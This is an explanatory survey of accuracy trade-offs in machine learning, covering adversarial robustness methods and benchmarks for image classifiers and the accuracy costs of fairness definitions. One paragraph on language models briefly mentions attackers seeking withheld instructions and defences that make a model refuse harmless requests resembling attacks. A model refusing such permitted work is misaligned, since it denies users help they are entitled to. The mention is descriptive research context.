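Papers on robustness usually report the clean and robust accuracy of a defended network but not the accuracy of an ordinary one. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The baselines include the best and the median ordinary model on public leaderboards, the best model available in the year the robust one appeared, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points.

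| Benchmark and allowed change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched network | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ρ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ρ = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ρ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ρ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

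The choice of baseline can double the apparent loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap is 17.9 points to the best ordinary model but 8.5 to one with a matched architecture, because the best ordinary models use stronger architectures. On CIFAR-10, comparing models from the same year changes the gap very little, since ordinary networks had nearly reached their present accuracy by 2019.

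For 94 of the 184 matched models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture and used a related one. For WideResNet-70-16, a large image network popular in robustness research, the substitute is WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel seems to have used this CIFAR-10 score for CIFAR-100 as well. The MeanSparse version of WideResNet-70-16 has 75.13% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and is listed as 20.21 points below its match, which implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a smaller relative, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap less than six points. The mean gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 from exact matches is a safer figure, although it rests on only ten models. Some of the paper's figure captions also conflict with its tables. One gives the clean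 accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as below 64%, which is impossible because the mean is 87.5%.

Two robust models beat their matched baselines by about 0.4 points each, but neither is strong evidence that robustness can come without a loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was only approximately matched to its baseline, and no exactly matched robust model on that dataset beats its own. For the ImageNet model, Bunzel took the baseline accuracies from networks trained with their original recipes, although better recipes now exist for some of them.

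These averages also include many older networks. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a 2018 network with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Because both rose together, much of the early loss in accuracy came from limited data, network size or training rather than from an inherent trade-off.

The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust networks is small when they share an architecture and the robust one has plenty of training data. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A robust network with the same architecture, trained with ten million synthetic images, has 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.1 points below the ordinary network's, or 2.3 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel uses for the architecture.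 Another robust WideResNet-28-10 has higher robust accuracy (67.73%) but lower clean accuracy (92.16%), so part of the trade-off remains even among recent networks. The ordinary network was trained without synthetic images, so the comparison may favor the robust ones.

Bunzel's newest models date from 2024. The leaderboard had no stronger CIFAR-10 network in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the one from Bartoldson and colleagues first in June. Research has continued with *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), in which the classifier learns from diffusion models' internal features as well as their synthetic images. Adding those features raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

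### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

On all three ℓ∞ benchmarks, the robust model closest to the best ordinary one was a hybrid of two networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the class probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one:

mixed probability = (1 − w) × ordinary + w × robust

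The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Suppose the robust network has weight w = 0.8 and the image shows a cat. If the robust network is narrowly wrong, giving cat 0.45 and dog 0.55, and the ordinary network gives cat 0.95, the mixture gives cat 0.55 and classifies the image correctly. If an attacker makes the ordinary network give cat 0 but the robust network still gives cat 0.7, the mixture gives cat 0.56 and is still right.

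A proof of robustness for the robust network can extend to a fixed mixture in which that network has weight w. In the worst case, an attacker makes the ordinary network assign probability 1 to a wrong class, which adds 1 − w to that class's score in the mixture. The mixture still picks the right class if the robust network's lead for it, multiplied by w, is larger than 1 − w. With w = 0.8, that lead must be more than 0.25 for every allowed change to the input. With w = 0.5, it would have to be more than 1, which is impossible for probabilities.

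Bai and colleagues also train a third network that adjusts w for each image, relying more on the robust network when the image looks attacked. This improves accuracy further, but the third network, like other attack detectors, may fail against kinds of attack that were absent from its training. *MixedNUTS* (2024) uses no third network. It transforms the robust network's scores before mixing to increase the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. A simple search sets the transformation's few parameters.

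| Benchmark | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Most robust single network | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | Most robust single network | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. That gain recovers more than a third of the 21 points by which the single network trails the best ordinary model, so at least this part of the loss was not necessary for roughly that level of robustness. On CIFAR-10 the trade-off is worse, with a gain of 1.5 points of clean accuracy and a loss of four points of robust accuracy. The hybrids also have advantages besides mixing, since their ordinary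 halves were pretrained on large image collections and the CIFAR versions of MixedNUTS have about 500 million parameters in total. Even so, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model was 4.27 points on CIFAR-10, 9.52 on ImageNet and 10.87 on CIFAR-100.

### What larger networks and more data bring

To find out how far adversarial training could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack, which in its simplest form is

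loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/nᵇ

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. As p and n grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Getting close to that ceiling would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The formula had practical value too. It showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network with less than a third of the parameters beat it by one point at the same training cost.

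To see where the ceiling came from, the team examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The team judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, for instance because the attack had made a horse look like a deer. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. If people would classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, almost exactly at the predicted ceiling. Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

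This qualifies the argument from human vision. The assumption that an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 preserves the label apparently fails for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, in which case no training method can achieve full robust accuracy. The 7% figure is rough because the study had only three human participants, all from the research team, and its attack targeted one network. A search for changes that fool people might invalidate more images. The close match between the human score and the fitted ceiling could also be partly luck, since the fit extrapolates far beyond any network in the study. Invalid images explain at most about a quarter of the network's errors under attack.

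Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied the effect of data on a wider range of changes. They tested 36 image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against geometric patterns laid over the picture, inserted objects, blur and other corruptions, and changes of artistic style. For each model they measured how often a change spoiled an answer that had been correct. With n training images, the fitted average was

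spoiled answers (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(n)

The line falls from about 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion, so more than 18,000 times as much data removes only about a third of the failures. Models with ten times as many parameters had failure rates 13.4 points lower on average, but larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Careful data selection seemed to matter more than volume. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a failure rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many images.

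The results show that ordinary growth in data improves robustness slowly. They do not show how the 36 models would perform under AutoAttack, because these changes were not found by searching within a fixed radius. Six people who classified images under one of the most damaging patterns stayed above 93% accuracy at every strength.

### Exact verification

One way to prove a network robust is to turn it into a set of equations and have a solver search for a change to the input that flips the answer. Many networks consist of linear steps and units called ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. If each unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy. But if the allowed changes can switch 50 units either way, there may be 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion, and large networks have far more than 50 such units.

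Brau and colleagues recount that Katz and colleagues proved exact verification of ReLU networks to be NP-complete, so this difficulty is not just a shortcoming of present solvers. Anyone who has found a harmful change can check it quickly by running the network, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a change, or rules it out, in every case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems for which no fast solution is known. The result concerns the hardest cases, so verifiers can still succeed on small networks or on networks trained to be easy to verify.

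Most current verifiers therefore approximate. They compute a region guaranteed to contain every output that the allowed changes can produce. If the answer is the same throughout the region, the network is proved robust on that image. The region is usually too large. Suppose two units receive the same input, which can range from −1 to 3, and a later unit subtracts one output from the other. The true result is always 0, but a verifier that tracks each unit separately finds only that both outputs lie between 0 and 3, so it computes a range of −3 to 3 for the difference. This excess builds up from layer to layer, so the verifier often returns "unknown".

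Training can keep the region small. RobustBench includes a five-layer network trained this way that is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images at ρ = 8/255. It still classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two numbers. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, about half that of an ordinary network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the answer with the most votes. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the change that it can withstand. If the winning class would get a share v of the votes over all possible noise, and the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel, no change with ℓ2 size below

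σ × Φ⁻¹(v)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(v) is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share v of it lies. The reason is that moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The votes can drop fastest if the classifier has a flat boundary directly in the way, and for a vote share of v, that boundary lies exactly σ × Φ⁻¹(v) from the image. With σ = 0.25, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58.

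Nobody can compute v exactly, so developers estimate it from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that v is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.37. If 10,000 copies agree, the radius rises to 0.80. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) cite the number of runs required as a main drawback. A single image can take thousands or tens of thousands, so most studies test at most 1,000 images. They also argue that the remaining chance of a false certificate, typically below 0.1%, makes the method unsuitable where security is critical. How much that chance matters depends on the use, since most classifiers make ordinary mistakes far more often.

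Smoothing works with any classifier and scales to large images, but it also lowers accuracy because the classifier has to recognise objects in noisy images. A larger σ increases the radius that can be certified but hides more of the detail that distinguishes similar classes.

### The Lipschitz certificate

If a network has a known Lipschitz constant L, a robustness certificate can be computed with one run of the network. The network scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r. Let m be the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. The network's answer can change only if another class's score reaches that of the class it originally picked.

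The cheapest way to close the margin is for the top score to fall by m/2 while the rival's rises by m/2. By Pythagoras, the list of scores then moves by √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. A change of size r cannot move the scores that far if L × r is less than m/√2, so the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

m / (√2 × L)

With a margin of 0.3 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.3/1.414, or about 0.21. Doubling L to 2 would halve the radius.

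Any standard feed-forward ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant, but developers rarely know a useful value for it. They can get an upper bound by multiplying the constants of the layers, but this bound is usually far too large. Thirty layers that each stretch distances by at most 1.5 give a bound of about 190,000, even if no change to the input is stretched in every layer. With that bound, a margin of 0.3 certifies robustness only to extremely small changes in the input.

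The usual solution is to build every layer so that it cannot stretch distances, which keeps L at 1 for the whole network. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, suit this well because they do not shrink distances either. But after an ordinary training step the matrices are no longer orthogonal, and making them orthogonal again takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues instead update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which keeps it very nearly orthogonal, and correct the accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. They also prove that a filter applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore combines neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels instead of using the usual filters.

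### How LipNeXt changed as it grew

Hu and colleagues published LipNeXt in January 2026 and reported its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42).

| Training data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, ρ = 0.14 | Certified, ρ = 0.28 | Certified, ρ = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
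| CIFAR-10 only | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| With synthetic images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| With synthetic images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra data, quadrupling the network's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues report that clean accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy kept falling in still larger networks, which they attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic images raised every figure for the same 256-million-parameter network, by as much as 11.6 points at the largest radius. Much of the loss therefore came from limited data. Doubling the size again brought clean accuracy to within a few points of an ordinary network's, but added only about one point of certified accuracy at ρ = 0.42.

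On ImageNet, provably robust networks are still much less accurate than other models. The best ordinary model has 91.0% clean accuracy, and an adversarially trained one has 78.8%. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at ρ = 0.14. A version trained for ρ = 1 reaches 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. Earlier Lipschitz networks reached at most 40.7% and 14.2% certified accuracy at these two radii. Hu and colleagues say the gains from size have not yet levelled off. In a test on 400 of the classes, certified accuracy at ρ = 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they made the layers four times as wide. On the full benchmark, however, going from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger one. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64.

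The CIFAR-10 results look better than those of adversarial training partly because the guarantee covers much smaller changes. An ℓ2 change of 0.14, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by less than one brightness level. The attacks on RobustBench may change every value by up to eight levels. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% therefore does not show that it is more robust than a network with 73.7% accuracy under those attacks.

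### What a certificate omits

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. Certified accuracy also measures correctness, because researchers know the labels of the test images. A hospital that runs the network on a new patient gets a radius with each diagnosis but no assurance that the diagnosis is right. Stability can be a fault if the radius is so large that an allowed change really makes a horse look like a deer, because a certified network still has to answer "horse".

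The guarantee also covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance. Turning a photograph by a few degrees or covering part of it can move it far beyond any certified radius, even though people still recognise the object. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifts of hue and saturation alone reduced networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Their own experiments suggest that training against one such change gives uneven protection against others. Networks trained on images covered with geometric patterns handled new shapes but not new colours.

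For language models, researchers have not agreed on which changes a robust model should withstand. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording may preserve it, so counting altered words does not separate harmless changes from important ones. Without an agreed set of changes, researchers cannot define ρ and have no counterpart to certified accuracy that covers everything an attacker might write, so developers can test only against known attacks. Attackers also often want something other than a wrong label, such as instructions that the developer meant the model to withhold. A defence can make the model less useful in ways that clean accuracy does not capture, such as by making it refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust. For a model of fixed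 size, extra computation helped attackers more than defenders, although larger models gained more from defensive training.

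## Fairness definitions and what each costs in accuracy

Developers have to choose which definition of fairness a network should meet, just as they have to choose which changes a robust network should withstand. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the definition of fairness they choose. Even a perfectly accurate network can violate some definitions, and an imperfect one usually can't satisfy all of them at once.

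### Four definitions

Suppose a network flags chest X-rays for urgent follow-up in two groups of 100 patients each. In group A, 50 patients are ill, and in group B, 30 are. These shares, 0.5 and 0.3, are the groups' base rates. In the formulas below, Y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, Ŷ is 1 if the network flags the patient and 0 if it doesn't, and G is the patient's group. The vertical bar means "among".

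Demographic parity means that every group receives the positive prediction at the same rate:

Pr[ Ŷ = 1 | G = A ] = Pr[ Ŷ = 1 | G = B ]

| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 40% |
| B | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 40% |

To flag 40% of each group, the network must miss ten ill patients in group A and raise ten false alarms in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers such parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law may require equal rates, but hard to justify when predicting crime.

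Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), means that every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate:

Pr[ Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A ] = Pr[ Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B ] for y = 0 and y = 1

| Group | Ill, flagged | Ill, missed | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
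|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 | 80% | 10% |

This network flags 45% of group A and 31% of group B, so it violates demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates.

Calibration within groups applies to networks that give a score S instead of a yes or no. Among patients with a score of s, a share s must be ill, whichever group they belong to:

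Pr[ Y = 1 | S = s, G = g ] = s for every score s and every group g

| Group | Patients with score 0.7 | Of these, ill | Patients with score 0.2 | Of these, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 42 | 40 | 8 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 80 | 16 |

A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of illness in both groups, so a doctor can read it the same way for every patient.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), requiring that similar people get similar predictions:

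D( M(x), M(x′) ) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures, from 0 to 1, how different two people are for the task, M(x) is the network's (possibly random) prediction for x, and D is the statistical distance between two predictions. For a yes or no answer, D is the difference in the probability of a yes.

| Pair of patients | Distance d | Probabilities of a flag | Difference D | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
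| P and Q | 0.10 | 0.80 and 0.55 | 0.25 | no |
| Q and R | 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | yes |
| P and R | 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.30 | yes |

This is a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, like the one behind robustness certificates, except that somebody has to supply the distance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) calls this the main practical obstacle, because people who are similar for one purpose may not be for another. The distance also determines how much accuracy the network loses. The network has to give everyone nearly the same answer if the distance places everyone close together, but it can treat the two groups very differently if the distance places them far apart.

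### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

If the calibrated network above flags everyone with a score of 0.7, it catches 84% of the ill patients in group A but only 47% in group B. It also raises false alarms for 36% of the healthy patients in group A and 9% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a calibrated network cannot avoid such differences unless the groups have equal base rates or the network predicts perfectly.

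Their proof uses average scores. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its healthy members and y the average score of its ill members. In a calibrated network, the scores of the patients in a group add up to the number who are ill, so the group's average score is b:

(1 − b)x + by = b

Rearranging gives x = (1 − y) · b/(1 − b). For group A, with b = 0.5, this is x = 1 − y. For group B, with b = 0.3, it is x = (3/7)(1 − y). If ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients do too, both equations must hold for the same x and y. This is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, so the network must give every ill patient a 1 and every healthy patient a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if a network nearly meets all three conditions, either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

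Chouldechova proved the corresponding result for yes or no predictions. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of flagged people who really are positive, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. Counting the people in each category gives

FPR = b/(1 − b) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates are proportional to b/(1 − b), where b is each group's base rate. With base rates of 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B, healthy people in group A get false alarms 2.3 times as often as healthy people in group B.

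She applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk. The score's developer replied that it had the same PPV for both groups. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If PPV and TPR were equal across the groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Both sides described the score correctly but disagreed about which definition of fairness mattered.

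The incompatibility theorem helps explain why some fairness definitions reduce accuracy, although it doesn't prove that they do. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proved that in many settings ordinary training produces calibration within groups by itself. As the scores approach the most accurate possible, they violate demographic parity and equalized odds more strongly, so a developer who wants either property usually has to give up some accuracy.

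### The unavoidable cost of demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived a minimum cost for demographic parity. If 50 of 100 patients are ill and the network flags 40, it must have missed at least ten. More generally, a group's error rate is at least the gap between its base rate and the share that the network flags. Under demographic parity this share is the same number q for both groups, so

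error in A + error in B ≥ |0.5 − q| + |0.3 − q| ≥ 0.2

The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 0.2 here, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. The demographic parity table above reaches this minimum sum, with ten errors in each group. Allowing the flagging rates to differ reduces the minimum by the same amount, so a difference of 0.05 lowers it to 0.15.

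The bound covers every classifier, so more data or better training can't get below it. But it limits the sum of the two groups' error rates, and the overall error can be much lower. If group B makes up a tenth of the patients, a network can flag exactly the ill half of group A and half of group B. In group B, 20 of every 100 patients are then healthy but flagged, and the overall error is only 2%, all of it in group B. The bound also doesn't measure how much accuracy an imperfect network would lose by reaching parity. The error rates in the equalized odds table, 15% and 13%, already add up to more than 0.2. The bound therefore doesn't determine whether that network could reach parity without making more mistakes.

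### What equalized odds costs

A perfect classifier flags every ill patient and no healthy one, so it satisfies equalized odds whatever the base rates are. Enforcing equalized odds lowers accuracy when the network is imperfect and one group is harder to classify than the other.

Suppose half of each group is ill, and the network diagnoses patients from a single measurement that is normally distributed with variance 1 among both the ill and the healthy. The averages for ill and healthy patients differ by 3 in group A and by 2 in group B. With the best threshold for each group, the network misdiagnoses 6.7% of group A and 15.9% of group B. The table gives the lowest average error under each of four requirements, assuming the groups are the same size.

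| Requirement | Ill patients missed, A | Ill patients missed, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.9% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 11.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 11.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
| Equal true positive rates, group A unchanged | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| Equalized odds | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

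Requiring equal true positive rates lowers accuracy by less than one point because the developer can balance false alarms in one group against missed cases in the other. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to match across groups, so both groups need a pair of rates that the network can achieve for group B. The developer therefore has to make the network worse for group A, for instance by having it answer at random for some of that group's patients, without any benefit to group B.

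*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces the conflict to this difference in how well the data separate ill from healthy people. It measures the separation with Chernoff information, which for these bell curves is the squared distance between the averages, divided by 8. This gives 1.125 for group A and 0.5 for group B. If the values differ, equalizing the error rates makes the classification worse for at least one group. Collecting another feature can raise the lower value, so this part of the accuracy loss is unavoidable only with the features the network already has. For example, a second scan that moved the averages in group B to 3 apart would cut its errors to 6.7% and remove the conflict.

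### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume the recorded labels are correct. Suppose 50 patients in group B are ill but doctors missed 20 of them, so the records show only 30. A network that identified all 50 would satisfy demographic parity and make no mistakes, but a test against the records would count 20 of its correct diagnoses as errors.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, call this label bias and argue that it accounts for much of the apparent conflict. Real datasets rarely include the unbiased labels, so they simulated them, including in a version of the COMPAS data. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones. However, the simulated true labels did not depend on group, and they acknowledge that their conclusion does not apply where base rates really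 differ. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2019), reviewers found the experiments weak but accepted the paper for its ideas.

*ABCFair* (2024) tested a range of fairness methods on real school-performance data that has both biased and unbiased labels. The methods were trained on the biased labels. Again, fairness appeared to reduce accuracy when measured against the biased labels but increased it when measured against the unbiased ones. Methods that looked best in the usual comparison did worse on the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, but it shows that the reversal can occur outside simulations.

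Data can also be biased because of who ends up in the dataset, which is called selection bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the experiments of Wick and colleagues and found that reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence, corrected for selection bias but not for label bias. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of bias the data has, and the data alone may not reveal it. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) offers a partial check by looking for a small set of training labels that, if changed, would change the network's prediction for a particular person. If the method finds one, the prediction depends on labels that may be biased, although the method can't show whether they are.

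Label bias is plausible for X-rays, where the classifiers that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues studied underdiagnosed the same groups that doctors may already have underdiagnosed. But some groups do differ in how often they have a disease. Heart failure is more common in old people than in young people, so a network that flagged both at the same rate would be wrong more often, even with accurate labels.

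### Measured costs

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured how much accuracy was lost by making predictions fairer in four programmes that could help only a limited number of people. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San José wanted to prioritize housing inspections, and El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state who were most likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

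Their models ranked everyone by risk and selected those at the top. Before any adjustment, the share of people in need whom the models found was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas programme, and the largest disparity, among students in El Salvador, reached 250%. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalize these shares, keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one, where disparities shrank substantially. Precision, the share of selected people who were in need, changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

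The result depends partly on the setting. The researchers point out that a programme with few places selects only from the top of the ranking, where many people on either side of the threshold are in need, so replacing someone from one group with someone from another loses little accuracy. They expect larger losses when a programme can help more people or when the model predicts much better for one group. They also equalized only true positive rates, the requirement that reduced accuracy less in the bell-curve example, and used models such as decision trees and logistic regression instead of neural networks.

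Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found a much larger accuracy loss from full equalized odds. He trained logistic regression models, which are simple linear classifiers, on four prediction tasks from US census surveys, such as income or employment, using 28 splits of the data by year and state and five runs of each. Setting thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, partly because it changed how many people got a positive prediction. Balanced accuracy, which weights the positive and negative classes equally, fell by 5.7 points. Among the cases where the method narrowed a gap by race or sex, only 1.7% stayed within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy.

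Most other recent measurements fall between these results. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) compared ordinary and fairness-constrained models on five datasets and found accuracy differences of at most six percentage points, with no difference on two of the datasets. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, cites research in which extra data or a correction for biased data improved both accuracy and fairness. These accuracy results are hard to compare because the studies enforced different definitions of fairness on different groups. A small loss from enforcing equal true positive rates is weak evidence that the loss from enforcing equalized odds would also be small, especially when equalized odds has to hold for many groups at once.

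### Levelling down

Average accuracy doesn't show which groups a fairness method makes worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many methods achieve equality partly by making the network worse for the group it served best, which they call levelling down. In their example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first lowers the threshold for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by marking some white patients as low risk, although this misses more of their cancers and helps no Black patient.

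Levelling down follows from the usual aim of keeping as much accuracy as possible. Changing the predictions the network is least sure about loses the least accuracy, and both groups have such predictions. A method that maximizes accuracy will therefore raise the detection rate in one group and lower it in the other until the two rates are equal. In the bell-curve example, equalizing true positive rates raised the share of missed cases in group A from 6.7% to 11.1%. Leaving group A unchanged and raising only group B's rate would have reduced accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 0.7. Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

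In Tomar's experiments, equalized odds thresholds reduced accuracy as much for the worst-off combination of race and sex as for the population as a whole. The method narrowed the gaps between groups mainly by making predictions worse for everyone.

Under a legal settlement, Meta adjusted how it delivers certain ads so that the people who saw them better matched the eligible audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the adjustment reduced disparities by the settlement's measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for the total number of views.

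Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as detecting at least 85% of cancers in every group. This protects the better-served group, but it can reduce accuracy more because the network has to change predictions it was more certain about. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down, though some combinations may be impossible to satisfy with the available features. Another approach is to improve the worst-off group as much as possible, but according to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), experiments show that this doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between groups.

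Developers can avoid some of the harm while keeping equality as the goal. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) points out that developers can often improve a model for one group without harming any other, which means the model was not on the Pareto front of group performance. Its method searches only the models on that front and picks the one that scores best on the developer's chosen fairness measure.

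### Why fairness in training may not carry over

Neural networks add a difficulty that simpler models mostly avoid. A common way to train for fairness is to add a penalty to the loss, for instance

J(θ) + α · | average loss in group A − average loss in group B |

where a larger α gives the gap more weight. But a large network can classify almost every training image correctly. Both groups then have almost no errors, equalized odds holds on the training data, and the penalty has little left to correct. The network can still make many more mistakes in one group when it sees new images.

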